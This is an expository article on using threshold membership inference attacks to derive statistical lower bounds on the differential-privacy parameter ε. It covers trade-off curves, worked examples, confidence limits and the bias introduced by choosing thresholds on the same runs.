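# Threshold membership inference attacks as lower-bound tests for differential privacy, and their limits

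## What does differential privacy promise, and how does a membership inference attack test it?

Differential privacy guarantees a limit on how much the output of a program that computes on personal data can depend on any one person's record. The program adds random noise to what it releases, which masks the small difference that one record makes. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) proposed releasing the true answer to a query plus random noise, with the amount of noise based on how far a single record can move the answer. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) gives the example of an average cholesterol level plus noise, and lists Google, Apple, Microsoft and the US Census Bureau among the adopters. Researchers call any randomised procedure that takes a dataset and releases an output a mechanism, whether the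 output is one noisy average or a neural network with millions of weights.

Two datasets are neighbours when one of them contains a record that the other lacks and they agree on everything else. (Dong and colleagues swap one record for another instead. A swap is a removal followed by an addition, so ε for swaps can be up to twice as large, but the reasoning is the same.) A mechanism M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

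Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The inequality must also hold with D and D′ exchanged, and for every S. The probabilities come only from the mechanism's randomness. The definition doesn't limit what an attacker knows, and *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) explicitly allows for an attacker who controls all the other records.

Suppose ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. Since e is about 2.72, an event that has a 1% chance without your record has at most a 2.72% chance with it. The event can be anything that follows from the output, such as an insurer reading a published figure and raising your premium. For likely events, the limit comes from applying the same rule to the chance that the event doesn't happen. If something has a 99% chance without your record, its chance with the record is at most about 99.6%. Because of δ, an event that is impossible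 without your record may still happen with it, up to one time in 100,000. Even with ε = 0, a δ this small allows a mechanism to pick one person at random out of 100,000 and publish that person's entire record. This is why Abadi and colleagues want δ below one divided by the number of records.

ε also limits how accurately an attacker can guess whether a record is in the data. If the attacker starts with even odds and δ = 0, their accuracy is at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) start from this formula in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*. The limit is 73% for ε = 1 and 88% for ε = 2, a setting they call not uncommon. For ε = 8 it is 99.97%, which barely constrains the attacker.

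### DP-SGD, accountants and the reason to audit

Private machine learning mostly relies on DP-SGD, differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Ordinary training takes a batch of examples, computes a gradient for each one (the direction of weight change that most quickly raises the error on that example), and moves the weights in the direction opposite to the average gradient. DP-SGD, in the version of Abadi and colleagues, includes each example in the batch at random with probability q, clips any gradient longer than a fixed bound C to that length, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum. Clipping limits what one example can contribute, and the noise hides a contribution of that size. Each of the thousands of training steps loses some privacy, and a calculation called an accountant combines these losses into a final ε for a chosen δ.

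Combining the ε of each step into a tight total is hard. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) point out in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* that simply adding them up gives totals far above 10,000 for accurate networks, while better accountants prove values below 10 for the same algorithm. For a single training run with q = 0.01, σ = 4, 10,000 steps and δ = 0.00001, Abadi and colleagues proved ε ≈ 9.34 with the best general theorem available to them and 1.26 with their own accountant.

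An accountant's ε is an upper bound, so the true privacy loss may be much smaller. It may also be larger if the code differs from the algorithm the bound was proved for. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 open-source libraries and found 13 privacy violations. An auditor runs the mechanism many times, tries to detect a record, and derives a statistical lower bound on the privacy loss. A lower bound above the claimed ε refutes the claim. A lower bound just under the claimed ε means that a better proof could not lower ε much. A lower bound far below the claimed ε is ambiguous, because either a loose proof or a weak attack would produce it. Jagielski and colleagues think it is hopeless to measure privacy definitively by experiment, because nobody can anticipate all future attacks, and they compare auditing to the way cryptanalysis informs cryptography.

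### The attack as a hypothesis test

The auditor fixes a dataset D, forms the neighbour D′ by adding a record called the canary, and runs the mechanism on one of the two. The attack then uses only the output to decide between the null hypothesis that the canary was absent and the alternative that it was present.

A threshold attack decides in the simplest possible way. It computes a score from the output, a single number that tends to be higher when the canary was present, and guesses "member" when the score is at or above a fixed threshold t. It can err in two ways, and each has its own rate:

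- the false positive rate α = Pr[score ≥ t | canary absent];
- the false negative rate β = Pr[score < t | canary present].

A mechanism might release the number of patients with some disease, plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. An attacker who knows everyone else's diagnosis subtracts the number of others with the disease and uses the remainder as the score. The score is normally distributed around 0 if the canary (a patient with the disease) is absent, and around 1 if the canary is present. With a threshold of t = 1, the attack wrongly guesses "member" 16% of the time when the canary is absent and misses a present canary half the time. Raising t to 2 cuts the false positive rate to 2.3% but raises the miss rate to 84%.

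For a trained model, an obvious score is the negative of the model's loss on the canary, because training lowers the loss on the examples it uses. This attack goes back to *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017). One attacker in that paper knows the distribution of the model's errors on training data and on fresh data, and guesses whichever source makes the observed error more likely. If the errors are normally distributed and larger on fresh data, this means guessing "member" when the error is small enough. An attacker who knows only the standard error on the training data can use that as the cut-off. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) describes the usual later form, which guesses "member" if the loss is below a fixed value, by default the expected training loss. On Purchase-100X, one of the datasets in that paper, no cut-off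 on the loss brought the false positive rate below 10%.

Yeom and colleagues defined an attacker's advantage as the true positive rate, 1 − β, minus the false positive rate, and proved that it is at most e^ε − 1 under ε-differential privacy. This bound is uninformative once ε exceeds about 0.69, because the advantage can never be greater than 1. Their experiment also drew the target record at random, so it measured the average risk to a member. Differential privacy limits the worst-case risk, so an auditor can choose both the target record (the canary) and the rest of the data to make detection as easy as possible.

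An audit's result also depends on how much of the mechanism's output the auditor sees. In a black-box audit, the attack uses the final model or only its answers to queries. In a white-box audit, the attack uses every noisy update during training, and the score can be a quantity such as the component of an update along the canary's gradient. The accountant's bound for DP-SGD holds even against a white-box attacker, so a black-box audit may give an estimate well below that bound even when the accounting is exact.

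### Why a test on one number is a fair test

A network has millions of weights and the score is one number, so it is reasonable to ask whether an audit of the score is still an audit of the mechanism. It is, and the argument is short. Fix a score function and a threshold t, and let S be the set of all outputs whose score is at least t. Guessing "member" is then the same event as the output landing in S. The definition of differential privacy already covers every set of outputs, this one included, so

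1 − β = Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D) ∈ S] + δ = e^ε · α + δ.

The argument holds for any score computed without knowing which dataset was used, because no computation on the output can increase the privacy loss (the post-processing property). *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) proves the general form, in which further processing of the output, randomised or not, cannot widen the range of error rates open to an attacker. *Auditing Differential Privacy Guarantees Using Density Estimation* (Koskela and Mohammadi, 2024) relies on this property to audit from samples of two one-dimensional distributions. A score function with access to the auditor's record of which dataset was used would "detect" the canary against any mechanism.

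Because of this property, no score can make a private mechanism look leaky except through sampling error, but a bad score can miss a real leak. This happened in the first audit of DP-SGD along these lines, by Jagielski and colleagues. They began with a standard backdoor attack, which plants examples bearing a small visual pattern and checks whether the model reacts to it. On the Fashion-MNIST image dataset, the attack gave a lower bound on ε of at most 0.11, even though the training added no noise and so had no finite ε. The training did clip gradients, which weakened the attack. They then built planted examples that push the model in the direction where its weights vary least from run to run, and the resulting lower bounds against DP-SGD came within roughly a factor of ten of the proven upper bound.

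### Trade-off curves

Dong and colleagues credit Wasserman and Zhou (2010) with first reading differential privacy as a statement about hypothesis tests. Wasserman and Zhou treated the case δ = 0. Kairouz and colleagues extended the result to any δ and proved the converse, so that the two formulations are equivalent: a mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private exactly when every attack, on every pair of neighbours, satisfies both

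α + e^ε · β ≥ 1 − δ and e^ε · α + β ≥ 1 − δ.

An auditor who measures α and β can solve these for ε, which is the basis of every threshold audit. Su (2024) argues in *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* that hypothesis testing is the right language for all definitions of differential privacy.

The inequalities also suggest a picture. Put α on the horizontal axis and β on the vertical one. Every attack is a point, and an attacker wants to be near the origin, where both errors vanish. For each false positive rate there is a lowest false negative rate that any attack can reach, and these lowest values form the trade-off curve. If P is the distribution of outputs without the canary and Q the distribution with it, the curve is

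T(P, Q)(α) = inf { β of an attack : its false positive rate is at most α },

where the infimum runs over all attacks, including ones that toss coins. Blind guessing gives the straight diagonal β = 1 − α, and the further the curve sags below that line, the more the mechanism leaks. By a classical result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the attacks that lie on the curve are those that threshold the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the output is with the canary than without it. So one number per output is enough to reach the whole curve, provided it is the right number.

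Dong and colleagues turned the curve itself into a privacy guarantee. A mechanism is f-differentially private if T(M(D), M(D′)) ≥ f for all neighbours D and D′, where f is some fixed trade-off curve. Their null hypothesis is that the person is present. Exchanging the hypotheses changes nothing here, because neighbours count in both orders and f can therefore always be symmetric about the line α = β. The ordinary (ε, δ) guarantee is the special case

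f(α) = max { 0, 1 − δ − e^ε · α, e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − α) },

which is two straight segments with a corner where both error rates equal (1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε). For ε = 1 and a tiny δ the corner is at about 27%.

Another special case needs only one parameter. A mechanism is μ-Gaussian differentially private if telling D from D′ is at least as hard as telling a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 from a draw from one with mean μ, both with variance 1. With Φ the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, the curve is

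G_μ(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ).

Dong and colleagues call μ = 0.5 reasonably private, μ = 1 borderline, and μ = 3 basically non-private. At μ = 3, an attacker can hold both error rates at 7%. The noisy patient count above has μ = 1, as does any Gaussian mechanism whose noise has a standard deviation equal to the largest change one record can cause.

A mechanism with a smooth curve like this satisfies infinitely many (ε, δ) pairs at once, each giving two straight lines that touch the curve from below. The function that assigns to each ε the smallest valid δ is the privacy profile, and it carries the same information as the curve. For Gaussian noise it is

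δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

For the patient count, ε = 1 requires δ = 0.127, while δ = 10⁻⁵ requires ε of about 4.4. Quoting only one pair can mislead. Kulynych notes in *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ! Reporting privacy guarantees in machine learning* that a Gaussian mechanism with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵ is less private than one with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹.

### Two shapes: coin flips and Gaussian noise

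Randomised response is an old survey technique for embarrassing questions. The respondent flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and answer yes or no according to the second flip. The answer is therefore true three times in four. Applying this to the question "is the canary in the data?" gives a mechanism with δ = 0 and e^ε = 3, so ε ≈ 1.10. With only two possible outputs, the only sensible attack is to believe the answer, which gives a false positive rate and a false negative rate of 1/4 each. The other points on the trade-off curve come from ignoring the answer some or all of the time, so the curve is a straight line from (0, 1) to (1/4, 1/4) and another from there to (1, 0).

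The curve for the noisy patient count has no corner. It drops steeply from (0, 1), bends gradually through the point where both errors are 31%, and flattens out towards (1, 0). Every threshold on the score gives a different point of it. The formulas give these values:

| False positive rate | Lowest false negative rate, coin flips (ε = ln 3) | Lowest false negative rate, Gaussian noise (μ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
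| 0.1% | 99.7% | 98.2% |
| 1% | 97.0% | 90.8% |
| 10% | 70.0% | 61.1% |
| 25% | 25.0% | 37.2% |
| 50% | 16.7% | 15.9% |

The curves cross, so neither mechanism is more private at every false positive rate. At a false positive rate of 25%, an attacker detects more canaries under randomised response than under Gaussian noise. At 1%, the attacker detects 9.2% of them under Gaussian noise and 3% under randomised response. The true positive rate under randomised response is never more than three times the false positive rate. Under Gaussian noise, the ratio of true to false positive rate grows without limit as the threshold rises, so the Gaussian mechanism has no finite ε at δ = 0.

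Kulynych remarks that no single μ describes randomised response precisely. DP-SGD is often much closer to the Gaussian shape. For one training configuration with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵, the exact curve is almost indistinguishable from the curve for μ = 1.57. By the formula above, the best attack that balances its two errors gets about 22% of its guesses wrong on such a run, whereas the pair (8, 10⁻⁵) alone would allow an error rate as low as 0.03%.

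## How do the error rates of one threshold give a lower bound on ε?

An auditor who has measured the two error rates of a threshold attack can solve the inequality 1 − β ≤ e^ε · α + δ for ε. The auditing literature mostly writes FPR for α and FNR for β. It also uses the true positive rate, TPR = 1 − β, which is the probability of guessing "member" when the canary is present, and the true negative rate, TNR = 1 − α, which is the probability of guessing "non-member" when it is absent.

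### Deriving the bound

In this notation, the inequality is TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ. Subtracting δ, dividing by FPR and taking logarithms gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

That inequality came from applying the privacy definition to S, the set of outputs whose score is at least t. Now apply the definition to the complement of S, the outputs with a score below t, with D (the dataset without the canary) on the left:

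Pr[M(D) ∉ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∉ S] + δ.

Here the left side is the TNR and the probability on the right is the FNR. The same three steps give

ε ≥ ln((TNR − δ)/FNR).

Both statements are true of any (ε, δ)-private mechanism, so ε is at least the larger of them:

ε ≥ max{ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR), ln((TNR − δ)/FNR) }.

The auditor computes one lower bound on ε from the true-positive rate and another from the true-negative rate, and keeps the higher. Applying the definition of differential privacy to both guesses and both orders of the datasets gives four inequalities, but two of them, FPR ≤ e^ε · TPR + δ and FNR ≤ e^ε · TNR + δ, hold automatically whenever TPR is at least FPR. If an attack guesses "member" less often when the canary is present, the auditor can reverse its guesses. When FPR and FNR add up to 1 − δ or more, neither bound is positive and the auditor reports 0.

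*Optimal Noise Adding Mechanisms for Approximate Differential Privacy* (2013) uses essentially this derivation to argue that the two error rates cannot both be small. *Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021) used it to audit DP-SGD for any δ, where earlier work had treated δ as negligible. Auditors still use the formula in 2026.

### A worked example

The noisy patient count has scores distributed as N(0, 1) without the canary and N(1, 1) with it. Put the threshold halfway, at 0.5. Then

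FPR = 1 − Φ(0.5) = 0.309 and FNR = Φ(0.5 − 1) = 0.309,

so TPR and TNR are both 0.691. The two bounds coincide at ln(0.691/0.309) ≈ 0.81, and a δ of 10⁻⁵ changes only the fifth decimal place.

If someone claimed ε = 0.5 for this mechanism, the definition would allow a TPR of at most 1.65 × 0.309 ≈ 0.51. The attack reaches 0.69, so the claim is false. A claim of ε = 1 would allow a TPR of up to 0.84, so this attack doesn't rule it out, but that claim is also false because the count needs an ε of about 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

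### Why both directions matter

Moving the threshold changes which of the two bounds is larger:

| Threshold | FPR | FNR | True-positive bound | True-negative bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 84.1% | 2.3% | 0.15 | 1.94 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 15.9% | 0.52 | 1.15 |
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 30.9% | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 50.0% | 1.15 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 84.1% | 1.94 | 0.15 |

The pattern is general. The true-positive bound is larger when (TPR − δ) · FNR exceeds (TNR − δ) · FPR, and the difference between these products factors into

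(FNR − FPR) · (1 − δ − FPR − FNR).

The last factor is positive for any attack that gives a bound above zero, so the true-positive bound is larger exactly when false positives are rarer than misses. The larger bound comes from the true positives at a high threshold, where the attack guesses "member" only when the evidence is strong, and from the true negatives at a low threshold.

Because Gaussian noise is symmetric, an auditor using only one of the formulas could still reach any value in the table by moving the threshold. This fails for asymmetric mechanisms. For example, a buggy program might print an error message in one run out of ten when the canary is missing, and never when it is present. The only sensible attack guesses "non-member" on seeing the error and "member" otherwise. It has TPR = 1 and FPR = 0.9, so the true-positive bound is about 0.11, which looks harmless. But its TNR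 is 0.1 and its FNR is 0, so the true-negative bound is infinite for any δ below 0.1. Only the true-negative bound shows that the program has no finite ε at those values of δ.

### Two bins and the hockey-stick divergence

A threshold sorts all outputs into two bins, and the attack uses only which bin an output falls in. The audit therefore compares two distributions with two outcomes each, (TPR, FNR) when the canary is present and (FPR, TNR) when it is absent. In the worked example these are (0.691, 0.309) and (0.309, 0.691), the same distributions as randomised response with a 69.1% chance of a true answer. Koskela and Mohammadi show that the bound is exactly the privacy loss between the two binned distributions.

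To measure that loss they use the hockey-stick divergence. For distributions P and Q with densities P(x) and Q(x), it is

H(P‖Q) at level e^ε = ∫ max{0, P(x) − e^ε · Q(x)} dx,

with a sum in place of the integral when the outcomes are discrete. Only outputs that are more than e^ε times as likely under P as under Q contribute, and each contributes its excess. (The name comes from the graph of max{0, x − e^ε}, which is flat and then turns upwards like the blade of a hockey stick.) Together, these outputs form the event on which P exceeds e^ε times Q by the most, so the divergence is the smallest δ for which the privacy inequality holds for this pair at this ε. A mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private exactly when the divergence is at most δ for all neighbours, in both orders. The privacy profile is the largest such divergence over all neighbours.

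With two outcomes the integral has two terms:

max{0, TPR − e^ε · FPR} + max{0, FNR − e^ε · TNR}.

If TPR is at least FPR, then FNR is at most TNR and the second term is zero. Setting TPR − e^ε · FPR equal to δ and solving for ε gives the true-positive bound. Swapping the two distributions leaves TNR − e^ε · FNR, which gives the true-negative bound in the same way. The larger bound is the smallest ε at which both divergences are at most δ.

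Sorting outputs into bins cannot increase the divergence, because of the post-processing property, but it can reduce the divergence a lot. At ε = 1, the patient count has a divergence of 0.127, which falls to zero after binning at 0.5.

### What a bound above the claim proves

A privacy guarantee covers every pair of neighbouring datasets and every event, so a single exception refutes it, even an unrealistic one. *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) treats a pair of error rates as a counterexample to every ε whose privacy region excludes that pair, and takes the supremum of those values as the lower bound.

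In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) refuted a published privacy claim for Backpropagation Clipping this way. Backpropagation Clipping is a variant of DP-SGD that clips each layer's inputs and error signals instead of whole gradients. Its open-source code trained a digit classifier to 98.9% accuracy on the MNIST dataset with a claimed ε of 0.21 at δ = 10⁻⁵, which would have beaten the state of the art by a factor of 30. As the canary, they used a mislabelled test image with a checkerboard pattern in one corner. They trained 100,000 models without it and 100,000 with it, and guessed "member" when the loss on the canary was below 2.64. This gave 174 false positives and 4,922 true positives.

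The raw rates give a true-positive bound of about 3.3. After allowing for sampling error, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that ε exceeds 2.79, with a failure probability below one in ten billion. The true-negative bound from the same counts is only about 0.05, so an auditor who computed only that bound would have found nothing wrong.

An audit refutes a pair (ε, δ), so ε = 0.21 could still hold with a larger δ. Even with the cautious bounds on the rates (at least 4.491% true positives and at most 0.274% false positives), the hockey-stick formula requires δ to be above 0.04, about four thousand times the claimed value.

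The cause was a scaling mistake in the code, which divided the assumed maximum influence of one example by the batch size even though the clipping step had already accounted for it. This made the noise too small by a factor of the batch size (4,096 in the audited configuration). The developers accepted the finding. The audit could not locate the error, and a violation would have looked the same if the code had correctly implemented a wrong proof.

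### What a bound below the claim leaves open

Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2025), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing*, write that when an auditor fails to refute a guarantee, programmers and clients can be assured, at some level of confidence, that the implementation satisfies it. I think this is too generous as stated. The confidence level covers only the sampling error in one attack's error rates, not the possibility that another attack would have done better. By contrast, Tramèr and colleagues write that if their own canary had failed, this would not have confirmed the model's privacy, because the guarantee is about all possible samples.

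Annamalai and colleagues qualify this assurance. They note that an audit is not much use for finding bugs if it passes code that leaks twice its theoretical bound, and they define a tight audit as one that never underestimates the true privacy parameters. Passing a tight audit would confirm the claimed ε, but an auditor of possibly faulty code usually has no way to check that the audit is tight for that code. Even a lower bound just under the claimed ε doesn't show that the claim holds, since a bug could have pushed the true ε well above the claimed value while the attack detected only part of the leak. In their 2023 paper, Nasr and colleagues found bugs in DP-SGD code that earlier auditing techniques had missed.

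A low bound can also come from a weak attack rather than a more private mechanism. In the 2021 paper, Nasr and colleagues trained image classifiers on the CIFAR-10 dataset with a proven ε of 4, used a randomly chosen image as the canary, and thresholded the loss. This gave a lower bound of 0.31. To find out whether the proof was loose or the attack was weak, they strengthened the attacker step by step, until it could see every intermediate model, insert its own gradients and choose the whole dataset. The lower bound then matched the proven ε, which showed that the original attack had been weak.

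### Three places where a bound loses strength

Apart from sampling error, a threshold audit can give a lower bound below the true ε because of the choice of canary, score or threshold. The patient count illustrates each cause separately.

The bound depends on the auditor's choice of canary and of the remaining data. For example, if the canary is a patient who doesn't have the disease, the count is the same with and without the canary, so the two score distributions are identical and the bound is zero for every score and every threshold.

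Aketi, Ullah and Gade (2026), in *Canaries in the Bank*, measured the size of this effect in a realistic system. They audited Private Evolution, a method for generating synthetic text in which users vote for the candidate texts closest to their own records and a server releases only a noisy tally of the votes. The mechanism and its noise were the same in every audit, with a theoretical ε of 1.695. With an ordinary user as the canary and no changes to the candidates, the lower bound was about 0.27 on Yelp reviews and 0.25 on tweets. They then let the auditor replace 64 of the 8,192 candidates with probes matched to the canary. This raised the lower bound to at most 0.68 with canaries made of natural text and to about 1.1 with canaries made of random strings.

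The effect of a weak canary can be mistaken for an effect of the dataset. Lu and colleagues suggested that the empirical leakage of DP-SGD depends on the dataset. Nasr and colleagues (2023) attribute this apparent dependence mostly to weak attacks, since their stronger attack came close to the theoretical ε on a range of datasets.

The choice of score also affects the bound. If the canary is still the patient with the disease but the attack scores an output by the remainder's distance from zero, it treats a remainder of −1, which is evidence against the canary's presence, the same as a remainder of +1, which is evidence for it. With the threshold set so that the two error rates are equal, both rise from 0.309 to about 0.40, and the bound falls from 0.81 to 0.40. Auditors also have to choose a score, with less to guide them. Nasr and colleagues (2021) gave their attacker every intermediate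 model and could score a run by the canary's average or maximum loss over training. The maximum worked better for ε of 2 or less.

For the patient count, the gap between the bound and the true ε comes entirely from the threshold. The plain remainder is the best possible score, because a larger remainder always means a larger likelihood ratio, and the canary is the best possible because no patient can change the count by more than one. A threshold of 0.5 gives a bound of 0.81, while a threshold of about 4.88 gives 4.38, which is the true ε at δ = 10⁻⁵. But the false positive rate at the higher threshold is about one in 1.9 million, so an auditor who has to estimate that rate by running the mechanism needs millions of runs.

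## How is the bound computed from a finite number of runs, and how may the threshold be chosen?

An auditor can calculate the error rates of the noisy patient count from the normal distribution. For a trained network, the auditor has to estimate them by training it many times, with and without the canary, and counting how often the attack is wrong. These counts vary by chance, and the formula for ε amplifies that variation when one of the counts is small. Tramèr and colleagues give an extreme case. Suppose an attack guesses "member" in one of N runs with the canary and in none of N runs without it. The observed true positive rate is 1/N and the false positive rate is zero, so if 1/N is larger than δ, the formula gives an infinite ε. One more run of each kind might add a miss and a false positive. Both rates would then be 1/(N + 1), and the bound would be zero.

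### From error counts to a lower bound

The multi-run procedure, which Jagielski and colleagues applied to DP-SGD, replaces the observed rates with cautious ones:

1. Fix the canary, the score, the threshold t and the acceptable probability γ of a wrong result, usually 5%.
2. Run the mechanism n times without the canary and n times with it.
3. Count the false positives and the misses.
4. For each of the two error rates, compute an upper limit that fails with probability at most γ/2. Call these limits ᾱ and β̄.
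5. Report max{ ln((1 − β̄ − δ)/ᾱ), ln((1 − ᾱ − δ)/β̄), 0 }.

Most auditors use the Clopper–Pearson limit for step 4. For k errors in n runs, it is the error rate at which the chance of seeing k errors or fewer is exactly γ/2. Software computes it as the 1 − γ/2 quantile of the Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution. Because the limit uses the exact binomial distribution rather than a normal approximation, it is valid for any n and for error rates close to zero, where threshold attacks often give the strongest evidence.

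Both ratios in step 5 shrink when either error rate grows. If neither true rate exceeds its limit, the reported number is at most the value the formula would give with the true rates, which is at most ε. Each limit fails with probability at most γ/2, so the probability that either fails is at most γ. This reasoning needs no assumption about the mechanism or the score. *Empirical Auditing of Edge-Private Graph Generators* (2026), for example, uses the same one-sided limits to audit programs that release synthetic graphs. The confidence level describes the procedure, so if many auditors repeated the whole experiment with γ = 5%, at most about one in twenty would report a number above the true ε.

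For the patient count with n = 1,000 runs per side and a threshold of 0.5, an auditor can expect about 309 false positives and 309 misses. Both upper limits are then 0.339, and the bound is ln(0.661/0.339) ≈ 0.67. With 100,000 runs per side the bound would be 0.79, close to the 0.81 computed from the exact rates, so further runs at this threshold would add little.

### The ceiling set by the number of runs

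Suppose the attack makes no errors in 1,000 runs per side. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit on each error rate is then 1 − (γ/2)^(1/n), which is about 0.0037 at 95% confidence (γ = 0.05), because an attack with a true error rate of 0.37% would still make no errors in 1,000 runs 2.5% of the time. The lower bound on ε is therefore ln(0.9963/0.0037) ≈ 5.6, the highest this procedure can give for any attack on any mechanism with this many runs.

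Jagielski and colleagues used 500 runs per side and 99% confidence, which caps the lower bound on ε at 4.54. Their attack reached this cap against networks trained without noise from a fixed initialisation. The true ε there is infinite, so the 4.54 reflects only the number of runs.

At 95% confidence, the largest lower bound that n runs per side can support is roughly ln(n/3.7), so the number of runs needed to support a bound of ε grows in proportion to e^ε. Even a perfect attack needs about 11,000 runs per side to support a bound of 8, and about 81,000 to support a bound of 10. This explains the remark by Nasr and colleagues (2023) that a high level of confidence often takes thousands or millions of observations.

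For noisy mechanisms, the limited number of runs keeps the bound well below this ceiling. With 1,000 runs per side, the corrected bound for the patient count peaks at about 1.4 for thresholds slightly above 2. It falls at higher thresholds because the auditor sees too few "member" guesses to estimate either rate precisely. At 4.88, the threshold that gives the true ε when the rates are exact, the auditor would most likely see no "member" guesses.

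Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, calculate how much the correction can lower the bound. If an attack has eleven true positives and one false positive, the raw formula gives ln 11 ≈ 2.4, but the corrected bound is zero. This holds for both 1,000 and 100,000 runs, because the bound depends on the counts and hardly at all on n.

### Choosing the best threshold on the same scores

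The best threshold depends on the score distributions, which the auditor usually doesn't know in advance. Many published audits have therefore computed the bound at every observed score and reported the largest, which invalidates the confidence level.

The 95% guarantee applies to a threshold that the auditor fixed before seeing the scores. At each threshold, the limits may fail because the runs happened to contain unusually few errors there. If an auditor tried 100 thresholds and the failures were independent, the chance of at least one failure could be as high as 99.4%. The counts at all 100 thresholds come from the same runs, so failures tend to occur together and the overall chance is much lower, but it can still be well above 5%. Taking the maximum also tends to select thresholds where the limits have failed, because a failure makes the bound too large.

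Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, measured the effect by simulating audits with a known privacy parameter. They drew scores from N(0, 1) for runs without the canary and from N(μ, 1) for runs with it, so that thresholding the score is the optimal attack and the true privacy parameter is μ. They simulated 10,000 audits for each combination of μ (0.5, 1, 2 and 4) and sample size (100, 1,000 and 10,000 runs per side). Each audit converted its two upper limits into a lower bound on μ at 95% confidence. They counted how often the bound exceeded the true μ, which they call miscoverage. With a valid method, this should happen in at most 5% of audits.

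When the auditor reported the largest bound over all thresholds, miscoverage was above 5% in seven of the eight combinations with at least 1,000 runs per side. It was worst, at 19.4%, for μ = 2 and 10,000 runs. For μ = 1 it was 2.9% with 100 runs, 9.0% with 1,000 and 16.4% with 10,000. More runs therefore increased miscoverage, even though they brought the reported bounds closer to the true values. This is probably because more runs let the search reach further into the tails, where the counts are small and their noise is only weakly correlated with the noise in the middle.

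Nasr and colleagues showed that every threshold on a Gaussian trade-off curve corresponds to the same μ. This holds only for the true error rates, so it doesn't justify searching for the best threshold using the observed ones, as this simulation also shows. Any advantage one threshold has in the observed rates is noise, and taking the maximum selects for that noise.

Auditors have known about the problem. According to Modi and colleagues, Nasr and colleagues wrote in 2023 that searching for the threshold without a correction is "technically not valid" but has become common. Dorseuil and colleagues think the bias went unnoticed because most attacks were weak. A weak attack gives a bound so far below the theoretical ε that inflating it by 20% still leaves it below. The risk of a false alarm grows with the strength of the attack. With an optimal attack and an uncorrected search, an auditor could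 flag a correct implementation in up to one audit in five.

### Valid ways to choose a threshold

An auditor can keep the confidence level by fixing the threshold in advance, by choosing it on separate runs, or by using confidence limits wide enough to cover every threshold under consideration. The table shows the bound each method gives for the patient count with 1,000 runs per side, 95% confidence, and error counts set to their expected values and rounded to whole runs. The holdout method uses half of the runs to choose the threshold, the Bonferroni correction covers 99 thresholds, and K-fold uses five folds. For holdout and K-fold, each row gives the bound if the selection step picks that row's threshold.

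| Threshold | Exact rates | Fixed in advance | Holdout | Bonferroni | DKW band | K-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 1.15 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 1.94 | 1.38 | 1.18 | 1.01 | 0.57 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 2.82 | 0.97 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |

**Fixed threshold.** This method uses every run for the estimate and needs no correction, so it gives the highest valid bound in every row. However, a poorly chosen threshold can lower the bound. An auditor who fixed the threshold at 0.5 would report 0.67, half of what a threshold of 2 would have given. An auditor may instead fix the false positive rate, by deciding in advance how many of the runs without the canary should count as false positives and setting the threshold to match. The false positive count is then not random, but Dorseuil and colleagues note that the Clopper–Pearson limit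 still holds.

With a holdout, the auditor picks the threshold on one set of runs and computes the bound on fresh ones. In 2020, Jagielski and colleagues trained 500 models with the canary and 500 without, tried all 1,000 scores as thresholds, and trained another 1,000 models for the estimate. The method loses power because it leaves fewer runs for the bound and because the choice of threshold is noisy. Modi and colleagues found that on their DP-SGD models, bounds were often 3 to 10 times looser with a holdout than without one.

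Choosing the threshold on held-out runs corrects only for the choice of threshold. Jagielski and colleagues also planted one, two, four or eight copies of the canary. They divided each bound by the number of copies, because k copies can raise the privacy loss at most k-fold when δ = 0, and reported the largest of the four results as valid with 99% confidence. Each of the four bounds fails with probability at most 1%, so the largest is guaranteed to hold with only 96% confidence. Tuning the training settings raises the same issue, so Modi and colleagues tuned theirs on separate models, which they discarded before the audit.

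With a Bonferroni correction, the auditor fixes a grid of m thresholds and computes each Clopper–Pearson limit with failure probability γ/(2m) instead of γ/2. All 2m limits then hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − γ, so the auditor may report the best threshold on the grid. The grid must not depend on the scores used for the estimate. For example, *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (2026), which audits successive releases of a model, uses 100 calibration runs to place 99 thresholds at the percentiles of the score, then computes the bounds from 1,900 separate runs at 98% overall confidence.

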